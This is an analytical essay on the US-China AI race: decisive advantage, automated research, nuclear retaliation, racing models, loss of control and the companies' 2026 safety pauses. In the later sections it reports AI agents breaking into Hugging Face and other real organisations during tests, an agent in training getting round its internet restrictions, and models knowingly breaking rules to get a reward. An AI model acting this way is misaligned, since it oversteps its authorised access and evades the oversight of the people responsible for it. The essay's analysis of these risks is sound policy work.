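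Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more guarded. In 2024 he wrote of "robust military superiority" for democracies, which *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats as much the same idea under another name. In January 2026 he wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity. He thought the "critical period" for building a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would very likely fall within those years, and he saw "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" during it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September he wanted the companies to go more slowly, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He still wants democracies to keep their lead over China.

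The argument for a critical period also depends on when that period falls. In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028, one with a commanding American lead and one in which China is level with the United States. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of Ding's ChinAI newsletter, questions the assumption that everything decisive will happen in the next two years. Amodei had published a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025, when he expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027. A forecast can reasonably be off by a year or two, but that is a serious error for anyone who wants to make large sacrifices for one particular window.

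The belief that a lead in AI would be decisive affects policy whether or not it is true. In exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised the US government during an imaginary AGI crisis. Those who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

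### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI now does much of the programming in AI research. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

A laboratory that writes code ten times faster makes discoveries less than ten times faster, because the rest of the work still takes as long as before. Suppose programming takes up half of a research project and AI does it in a tenth of the time. The project then takes 55% as long as before, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, research goes 5.3 times as fast, and the remaining tenth of the work takes up more than half of the project's new length. In AI research, that remainder includes waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, which a thousand artificial researchers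 would have to share.

The measured gains that companies and outside researchers published in 2025 were small. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, sped up one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Later tools seemed to help when METR repeated the experiment, but many programmers refused to do tasks without AI, which made the comparison unreliable. These results are limited evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, but they show why a company's impression of its own speed is weak evidence.

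Amodei says that AI has been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026. He knows more about this than almost anyone outside the companies, and he used the claim to argue for slowing down, which isn't an obvious sales pitch. But AI companies have also been buying more chips and hiring more people, which could explain some of the speedup. Outsiders can test how good a new model is, but they can't see how much of the improvement came from AI doing the research. AI is clearly helping with AI research, and the companies' accounts suggest it is helping a lot, but nobody outside the companies has shown that the process has become self-reinforcing.

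If AI takes over AI research, progress will keep accelerating only if improvements don't get harder to find too quickly. Let r be the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that more efficient software means more research. If r is 1.2, each doubling of the total effort takes 13% less time than the one before, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, and progress slows down. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in 2025 that r could well be above 1, but their data came from a period when human researchers had more chips every year.

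### How much a lag is worth

If the leader's capability doubles at a regular interval and the follower takes the same path after a lag of some months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

| Capability doubles every | Three-month lag | Six-month lag | Eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 256 |

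The top row is close to the recent pace of software progress. Eth and Davidson estimate that better software has had the same effect as doubling compute about every six months, and Sytsma (2026) uses their estimate in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The bottom two rows show what would happen if automated research made this progress three to six times as fast, which Eth and Davidson consider plausible.

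The effect of repeated doubling depends heavily on what is doubling. A company whose software is 64 times as efficient can run 64 times as many copies of a model on the same chips, or train a better one. But its model won't be 64 times as good at designing a submarine, and it may be hardly better at some tasks.

The fast doubling must also last as long as the lag. Suppose the leader's software doubles every month for four months and then reaches a limit. With a six-month lag, the leader is 16 times ahead for two months. The follower then goes through the same four doublings and catches up ten months after the leader's burst began. A leader in that position has to use its advantage to do something irreversible before the follower catches up.

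### Would superintelligence cancel nuclear retaliation?

A country can't dominate the world if an enemy can still destroy its cities. China has at least 600 nuclear warheads and Russia has thousands. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy these weapons before launch, keep the order to fire from reaching them, or shoot them down in flight.

Partial successes can multiply. If a surprise attack destroyed 90% of 600 warheads, 60 would remain, and if defences then stopped 90% of those, six would get through. Six hydrogen bombs could kill millions of people. If each stage were 95% effective, one or two would get through. The attacker would need to achieve these success rates on the first attempt, without a full rehearsal.

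**Cyberattack** is where AI has shown the most ability, both in finding software flaws and in attacking simulated networks. Even a sceptical essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, names an attack on the enemy's command and control as one of two ways superintelligence might bring dominance, the other being self-improvement that leads to an insurmountable scientific lead. In 2018 congressional auditors reported that Pentagon testers had routinely found critical security flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant even though the plant had no internet connection.

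But Stuxnet took years of preparation and damaged one plant, and Iran replaced the centrifuges. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to block every route from a leader to a launcher at the same time. Some of those routes use very little modern software. An American system for sending orders to nuclear forces used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, and British submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister with orders for the captain if the British government has been destroyed.

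**Tracking submarines** is hard because light and radio waves don't travel far in sea water, so navies mostly listen for them. AI can help pick out a faint engine from hours of recordings and combine sonar with other clues, but it still needs sensors close enough to hear something. If each sensor can detect a quiet submarine five kilometres away, covering 10 million square kilometres, roughly a sixteenth of the Pacific, takes about 127,000 sensors. The attacker also has to find every submarine. With a 90% chance of finding each of eight, the chance of finding all of them is 43%, and a single surviving American submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each. China has fewer and noisier submarines and depends more on silos and truck-mounted missiles. AI probably endangers the trucks most, because satellites and drones can look for them.

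**Missile defence** has too few interceptors, and better software can't make up for that. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California against long-range missiles, and they have hit the target in slightly more than half of their tests since 1999. Above the atmosphere, a light balloon decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. AI might get better at telling the two apart, but 44 interceptors can't stop hundreds of warheads even if they all hit. Interceptors in orbit could attack missiles before they release decoys, but most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the world at any given moment. A panel of the American Physical Society calculated in 2025 that stopping ten solid-fuel missiles launched together would take about 16,000 orbiting interceptors.

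**Autonomous weapons** have come closest to destroying part of a nuclear force. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked nuclear-capable bombers at Russian airfields with 117 drones it had smuggled nearby in trucks. American officials estimated that the attack destroyed about ten aircraft. Human pilots flew the drones remotely, with some automatic guidance. But the bombers were parked in the open, and a small drone can't break open a missile silo or reach a submerged submarine.

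On present evidence, none of these technologies would prevent a large nuclear power from retaliating, and nobody has shown that all four together would. A proponent can fairly answer that present evidence is a poor guide to superintelligence, which might invent a sensor or weapon that no physicist has thought of. That can't be ruled out, but it is a conjecture about physics as well as AI. A president who ordered the attack would also be risking dozens of cities on an AI system's assurance that an untried plan would work, so the weaker side could deter the attack as long as the president had doubts.

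The threat of nuclear retaliation protects a country from conquest but not from every defeat. A rival with a large lead in AI could still win a limited war over Taiwan, for example, if neither side dared to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons also don't keep a rival from becoming much richer.

### RAND's model of economic dominance

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, built a model to find out when an early lead in AGI fades and when it becomes what he calls a *decisive economic advantage*. He means that the leader's advantages keep reinforcing one another, so the follower cannot restore the balance in time, whatever it does. This condition is weaker than Bostrom's, because the leader may be unable or unwilling to use its wealth to coerce anyone.

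He assumes two blocs, a leader and a follower, and an AGI that can do any job a person can. A shortage of workers therefore no longer limits production, and output depends on capital and on the combined labour of people and AI. He leaves out alliances, most trade, and the possibility that the leader loses control of its AI.

At the centre of the model are two gaps. Let x be the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and z its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both measured in logarithms so that equal steps stand for equal ratios. After the initial head start is over, and as long as there are enough chips, they change like this (p and q replace Sytsma's own symbols):

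dx/dt = px + βz

dz/dt = ρx + qz

The coefficient β measures how much developers learn from wider use, and ρ measures how strongly improvements in AI encourage wider use. If p and q are negative, each lead tends to fade as the follower copies the leader. A value of −0.14, for instance, halves a lead in about five years if nothing else affects it.

These are nearly the same as Richardson's equations for an arms race, and the condition is similar. If p and q are negative, the leads disappear over time when pq is greater than βρ, meaning that copying outweighs the feedback between better AI and wider use. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, p and q are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. Since pq is 0.0625 and βρ is 0.005, the follower catches up, and the lead roughly halves every four years. In another, p and q are −0.2 while β and ρ are 0.9, so pq is 0.04, βρ is 0.81 and the lead grows. A leader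 that starts 10% ahead in both quality and use would be 21% ahead in each after one year, and would have 2.2 times the follower's level after three years and 23 times after five, if it never ran out of chips.

The lead in AI would run out, so Sytsma adds a gap in hardware to the argument. The leader spends part of its extra income on chips and data centres, but this advantage also fades unless the leader keeps investing. When demand for AI outgrows the available hardware, the shortage limits how much AI can be used.

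The model has two paths to dominance. In the first, p is positive, so better AI directly helps to build still better AI. This is the intelligence explosion in the second step of the chain. In the second path, AI doesn't improve itself, but income from it pays for hardware, which allows wider use. Developers learn from that use and improve the AI, which then brings in more income.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment reacted either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity.

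| Result over 20 years | Simulations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The lead tends to fade | 844 | 21% |
| The lead tends to grow, but income gap stays below 100-fold | 1,132 | 28% |
| The leader becomes at least 100 times as rich | 2,024 | 51% |

In the middle group, the leader was on average about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years, a lead few people would call decisive. To become a hundred times richer in that time, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

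The 51% depends on the range Sytsma chose for p, so it is not the probability of such a gap. Sytsma drew p evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which meant that about five-eighths of the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. These roughly 2,500 simulations produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps, so nearly four-fifths of them reached one. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, or about one in 18, and more than half tended back towards equality.

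The upper limit of 0.50 is a guess. Sytsma started from a fourfold speed-up in software progress and assumed that half of this progress matters for AI quality and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up to itself. If nearly everything leaked, the limit would be close to zero. He adds that if followers copied faster when they were further behind, a gap that grows without end in his model could instead level off at a large size.

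He then let the follower react once the leader was five times as rich. A medium-strength policy that restricted the leader's hardware and slowed its research prevented a hundredfold gap in 6% of the cases with an intelligence explosion and in 68% of those without one, though the second figure comes from only about 80 simulations. Acting earlier generally worked better. A country with a fifth of its rival's income would probably struggle to impose such restrictions unless it controlled a chokepoint.

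### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows by 20% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It starts with a third as much output as the rest combined, and this ratio rises by about 16.5% a year. Its output matches the rest's after about seven years and reaches 90% of the world total after about 22. If the others grow by 10% a year, it needs between 12 and 13 years to match them. No large economy has sustained growth of 20% a year, and most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

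In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson explores why a lead in AI might become decisive power, though he calls the analysis speculative. Today, a country can't simply use its output to make more workers. With AGI and robots it could, and the new workers would produce still more workers. The economy would then grow faster as it got bigger.

If two economies each grow at a rate proportional to their size, the larger one's lead widens. If one starts twice as large as the other, and they initially grow at 6% and 3% a year, then after ten years the larger is 2.5 times its original size and the smaller about 1.4 times. The ratio between them has gone from 2 to 3.5. After 15 years the ratio is 11. The equation makes the larger economy infinite before year 17, so it can't hold for long.

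Davidson then argues that if the other countries trade freely with each other, they act as one large economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. But the United States has only about a quarter. He points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

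No country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that suddenly ending trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, but he thinks a country approaching economic dominance might accept a short loss or threaten to end trade to get better terms. He is too optimistic about a country that would first have to learn how to make ASML's chipmaking machines.

Davidson himself thinks the strongest objection is that other countries would copy the technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the workers and factories best able to use them are outside the United States. Workers in a German factory might use an American model to learn how to build robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. To keep the advantage at home, the US government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Davidson therefore thinks one country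 could outgrow the rest only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc against authoritarian countries.

A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected fewer leaks after AIs take over the research, since no human employee would know the secrets or be able to sell them. This is a fair point about spies, but customers can still learn from a product even if AIs designed it.

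Anton Leicht worries more about countries with no frontier models of their own. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he expects the owners of frontier AI to keep pulling ahead while everyone else remains a customer. That could happen without any single country winning, since the United States and China could both pull ahead of Brazil without either dominating the other.

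### What a few months can't buy

Factories can't double in months as software can. According to Sytsma's sources, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. Davidson guesses that after AGI the world's physical capital might double in about a year, far faster than it ever has. Even at that speed, a country with a six-month head start could be 64 times ahead in software but have only 1.4 times as many drones, interceptors and undersea sensors as it would have had without the head start. Most ways to prevent nuclear retaliation require such equipment in huge numbers.

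Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, challenges Amodei on the same point: "How does a marginal advantage on a frontier model become military domination?" He complains that the argument ignores manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances once it turns to model capabilities. Amodei would presumably answer that he means a much larger gap than today's. In that case, the argument depends on AI research speeding up enormously, and today's lead of a few months matters only as a starting point.

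Critics also doubt that a lead becomes permanent once it passes some threshold. AI gets better at different things at different times, and a rival can respond to each advance by repairing its software, hiding its missiles or copying a new weapon. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States prepare similar responses so that it could survive coming second. Their strategy, "AGI Rideout", involves making the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and learning to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces.

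A threatened rival could also act before the leader finishes, by forming a coalition, cutting off supplies, sabotaging data centres or threatening war. Davidson deliberately sets military intervention aside, and Sytsma's model has no third countries that might join the weaker side. The United States would be particularly exposed to a coalition that included its chip suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but those countries depend on it for their security and might well take its side. If China were ahead, it would have far fewer allies that depend on it in this way.

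The last step of the argument has the least support. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than others. Britain led that revolution, but the United States had a larger economy by the 1870s and Germany was making more steel than Britain by the 1890s. Davidson suggests that a country could make its lead permanent by seizing the resources of the solar system, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy. This might work for a country that was far ahead, but it would have to build an industry in space before its rivals caught up on Earth.

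The argument depends mainly on its second and fifth steps. If AI speeds up research only moderately, a six-month lead amounts to a factor of two or three, and the slow contest over adoption that Ding describes matters more. If AI speeds up research enormously but the results leak within months, the leader gets a brief advantage that it can hardly use against a nuclear power. A country would have time to build what domination requires only if the speed-up were large and the results stayed secret. To keep them secret, it would probably have to stop selling its best models and lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

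## How the danger of losing control of AI changes the race

Unlike the battleships, spinning mules and oil wells of earlier rivalries, a superintelligence might not do what its owner wants, so a country racing to build one has to fear its own system as well as its rival's. Researchers call this danger *loss of control*, meaning that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can correct it or switch it off. If this is a serious possibility, winning the race may be no better than staying out of it, and could be worse than coming second to a careful rival.

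The Manhattan Project had one scare of this kind, when some of its physicists feared that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to accept a risk of three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the danger below that. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry that officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more, over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

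Nobody can do Compton's calculation for AI. Developers train a system by rewarding good results, but they can't see directly why it behaves well, and it may have learned to chase the reward instead of the purpose behind it. Whatever a system is trying to do, it will usually do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that some AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. One of its sources is a report on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is a long way from losing control of a superintelligence. The paper also quotes Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that it was zero.

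### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition between several teams to build the first powerful AI affects the chance of a disaster. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

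A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e = 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e = 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two bitter rivals (e = 1) with µ = 1, neither team knows how capable either one is. If both begin with complete safety, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 0.01. It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry a 1% risk of disaster, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is twice the loss, so the team lowers its safety, and its rival has the same reason to do so. As both become less safe, winning is worth less to them, and they stop at s = 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. Half of these races end in disaster.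 If both teams had kept to complete safety, each would have had the same even chance of winning, with no risk of disaster.

With n teams, safety settles at µ/(en), capped at 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ = 1, calculated from this and the paper's other formulas.

| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
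| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk. Having more teams usually raises it, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to lose by cutting corners on safety. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill and skill affects who wins much more than cutting corners does. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

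Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. This is only a weak argument for secrecy, because real teams already know something about their own strength, and the practical question is whether to tell them about their rivals. Telling them makes the race safer at e = 0.5 in the table. Between bitter rivals, it makes no difference at µ = 1 and makes the race more dangerous when skill matters more. At µ = 4, the chance of disaster for two bitter rivals is 8% if each knows only its own capability and 23% if each also knows the other's.

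The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that safety slows a team down. Some safety work also makes a product better, since customers don't want an AI that ignores instructions, and competition alone should produce that kind of safety. In the model, a team that loses by even a day also gets nothing from its own AI. If the follower still gets most of the benefits, as Jeffrey Ding's theory suggests, teams have less reason to take risks. The model's teams also can't inspect each other, make an agreement or stay out of the race. On the other hand, enmity between teams (e) never goes above 1, which leaves out a government that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory and would presumably take even greater risks.

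The model supports one argument for racing. When every team knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by e (up to complete safety), so a longer lead makes for a safer winner. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race because it could use part of a healthy lead for extra safety work. This would work only if the leader wanted to use its lead that way. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has announced a quest for AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. It is also unclear whether America's lead of four to eight months would be enough.

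### How safety research can raise the risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) explain in *Safety Not Guaranteed* how more safety research can backfire. In their model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology, and each decides when to use it and how powerful a version to use.

Suppose a state can deploy a modest system with a 2% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 30% chance, and it chooses the modest one. Researchers then cut the risk of the powerful system to 10%. The state may now switch to the powerful system, which would raise the risk it runs from 2% to 10%. Cutting the risk to 1% would have made everyone safer. Cutting it to 10% would also have helped if the state had been desperate enough to use the powerful system at 30%. Partial progress on safety is therefore more likely to help between bitter enemies, who are already taking the largest risks, than between milder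 rivals.

This result holds only if governments understand the danger and respond to it. A government that ignores a 30% risk won't change its behaviour when the risk falls to 10%, so the lower risk makes it safer.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If the two sides are bitter enemies and the follower still has a chance, it may deploy a system it barely understands because it has no other way to win. It becomes more careful if it catches up, and it gives up if it falls hopelessly behind. American chip controls could therefore make the race more dangerous, since they seem more likely to keep China some way behind than to make it give up.

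*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides similar evidence from an experiment in which pairs of human players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and brought larger rewards at first, but it built up a risk for the player who chose it. The opponent's actions, the fear of falling behind and early habits all helped explain the unsafe choices, which a taste for risk couldn't explain alone. However, the players weren't heads of government, and each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player.

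### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to superintelligence using the same assumptions that support racing. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. The paper examines what else would be true if both assumptions were right, without defending either.

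A rival that understood the stakes would see an American AI project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this if the rival didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be nobody to race against. It could try to keep the project secret, but that would be very hard with a project of that size. The rival might not attack if it expected to win, but then it would have to be so close behind that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Good security would stop spies from stealing the results and erasing the American lead, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

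A system that could defeat every army would also be a mortal danger to its own country if it escaped. It would have to improve so fast that other countries couldn't keep up, which would leave very little time to learn how to control it. Even if control worked, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of the American government, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it beat an authoritarian rival.

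Supporters of racing often treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call this a central tenet of the pro-racing view and reject it. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is really a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs are as follows:

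| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States gets 10p on average by holding back and 2p + (1 − p) by racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But the threshold depends on the payoff of 2 for racing while the other side holds back. If that payoff were 9, each side would have to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. If it were 12, both would race, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

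The best reply to Katzke and Futerman is an example in their own paper. Suppose the United States is 90% sure it can control a superintelligence, believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and regards Chinese dominance and an uncontrolled AI as equally bad. Building the system carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% chance, so a government that cares only about its own survival will build. An agreement with inspections could change that decision by making a Chinese project less likely. If it cut the 20% to 5%, holding back would be safer. The decision depends on whether a country is more likely to lose control of its own system than its rival is to build one, and nobody can measure either probability.

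The warning about democracy probably deters decision-makers less than it should. A president or general who expected to control the system might welcome the extra power, and China's leaders do not have a liberal democracy to protect.

### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. They identify three risks of racing: a rival may pull ahead, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races.

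They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. They worry more about misjudgment. Because AI capabilities can't be counted, both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. A weaker country might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, for fear of losing the chance to retaliate.

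One proposal is that countries share what they learn about controlling AI, even without a treaty, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. Similarly, during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

This advice seems to clash with *Safety Not Guaranteed*, but the locks were an easy case because the Soviet Union already had thousands of warheads in service. Making them safer wouldn't have tempted it to deploy weapons it had been too afraid to use. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now. If they are right, a half-finished method of control might persuade Beijing that it was safe to start, though a method that worked would be worth sharing with everyone.

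### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect countries to hold back voluntarily, because armies want the abilities that a moratorium would ban. They hope fear of sabotage will restrain countries instead. Under *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), any country that bids for dominance through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff. Rivals would begin by spying. They could then secretly corrupt a model during training, openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

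Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want both governments to make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

A large data centre is easy to find, but it is much harder to tell whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. AI companies already use their ordinary models to help build the next ones, so there may be no moment when a company's normal work visibly becomes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage gives a country a reason to let inspectors in. They also suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a site's code and report only whether it complied, though they call this speculative.

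A government that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project also has to choose the right time. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, and say that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. At that rate, a government that took three months to gather evidence and decide would give its rival two and a half years' worth of progress. If it acted without evidence, it would be attacking a nuclear power on a guess. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most willing to risk war once a rival's AI was clearly improving itself, which is also when the government would have the least time left to act.

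Sabotage works best against a single giant site. If a developer can spread its training evenly over ten sites and an attacker destroys seven, the other three can finish in a little over three times as long, and any copies of the model stored elsewhere survive. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that protecting a project is also slow and expensive, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. This is a good argument against bunkers, but it doesn't apply to ordinary buildings scattered over several countries. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, and then a saboteur wouldn't know which sites to attack.

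The most serious weakness of MAIM is credibility, because a threat deters only if the other side believes it. Secret sabotage is the least likely form to start a war, partly because training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, but a victim who blames a software bug has no reason to be afraid. Bombing is unmistakable, but the bomber would have to strike first and then face a nuclear-armed enemy. Nuclear deterrence is easier to believe because it threatens retaliation after an attack. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied to the idea in 2025 with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues concede that a desperate government might take the risk anyway, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

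The break-in at Hugging Face suggests how this could go wrong by accident. If the agents had escaped from an American test into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could easily have mistaken them for the start of a sabotage campaign. Clear rules about escalation don't help much when no human ordered the attack.

Sabotage could probably delay a superintelligence project by months, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. Fear of sabotage might make both sides more willing to accept inspections. Without inspections, each side would have to judge the other's intentions from stolen messages and electricity use.

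### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the two leading companies stopped some of their work for safety reasons. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It kept its largest planned run of this training on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had admitted that its models broke into three real organisations during tests. It halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

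OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's call for a slowdown that same month, also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress among companies, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators can make a company more careful, but they don't slow it down unless it acts on what they find. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay appeared.

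So companies can stop for a few weeks after a scare, even with competitors close behind. Neither company waited for the other to go first or asked for a promise from China. The two-week pause in August used up only 6% to 12% of a lead of four to eight months over Chinese competitors. The loss against other American companies was probably larger, so the pauses are better evidence of restraint than the comparison with China alone suggests.

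But these pauses were partial and followed the companies' own accidents, and outsiders had to rely on the companies' accounts of what had stopped. They don't show that a company would stop when a competitor was about to overtake it. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead, according to Semafor. The leader behaves the same way in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where a team takes precautions only as far as its lead allows.

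The pauses are even weaker evidence about governments, because the companies chose to pause on their own and President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to talk about AI, but the main American move since October has been the November rule on rented compute, which slows Chinese companies and leaves American laboratories free to continue. Nobody yet knows whether Washington would restrain its own companies if Beijing offered to do the same, or whether either government would believe the other. An agreement would also require each country to trust its rival for years, whereas a company that pauses can restart whenever it likes.

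## Whether the United States and China are in fact racing

If China isn't trying to build a superintelligence, the United States has much less reason to take risks to build one first. Outsiders can't know for certain what either country's leaders intend, but a government in a race should do four observable things: name the goal, fund it, respond to its rival's moves, and give up trade or caution to go faster. A country may show these signs in the race for customers but not in the race to AGI.

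### What the two governments say they want

American leaders are open about racing. Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump signed an order that made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the Action Plan followed in July. In November he launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI for scientific research, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Democrats say similar things. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, as warning that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere".

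Dominance is a broad goal, though. It covers chip sales, technical standards and weapons, and neither the January order nor the Action Plan makes building AGI a goal. The White House has since made its aims harder to interpret by adopting "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. Trump told reporters that "artificial" means fake, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November 2026 he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He had earlier said the same about AI, so the new wording doesn't mean Washington has decided to build a superintelligence.

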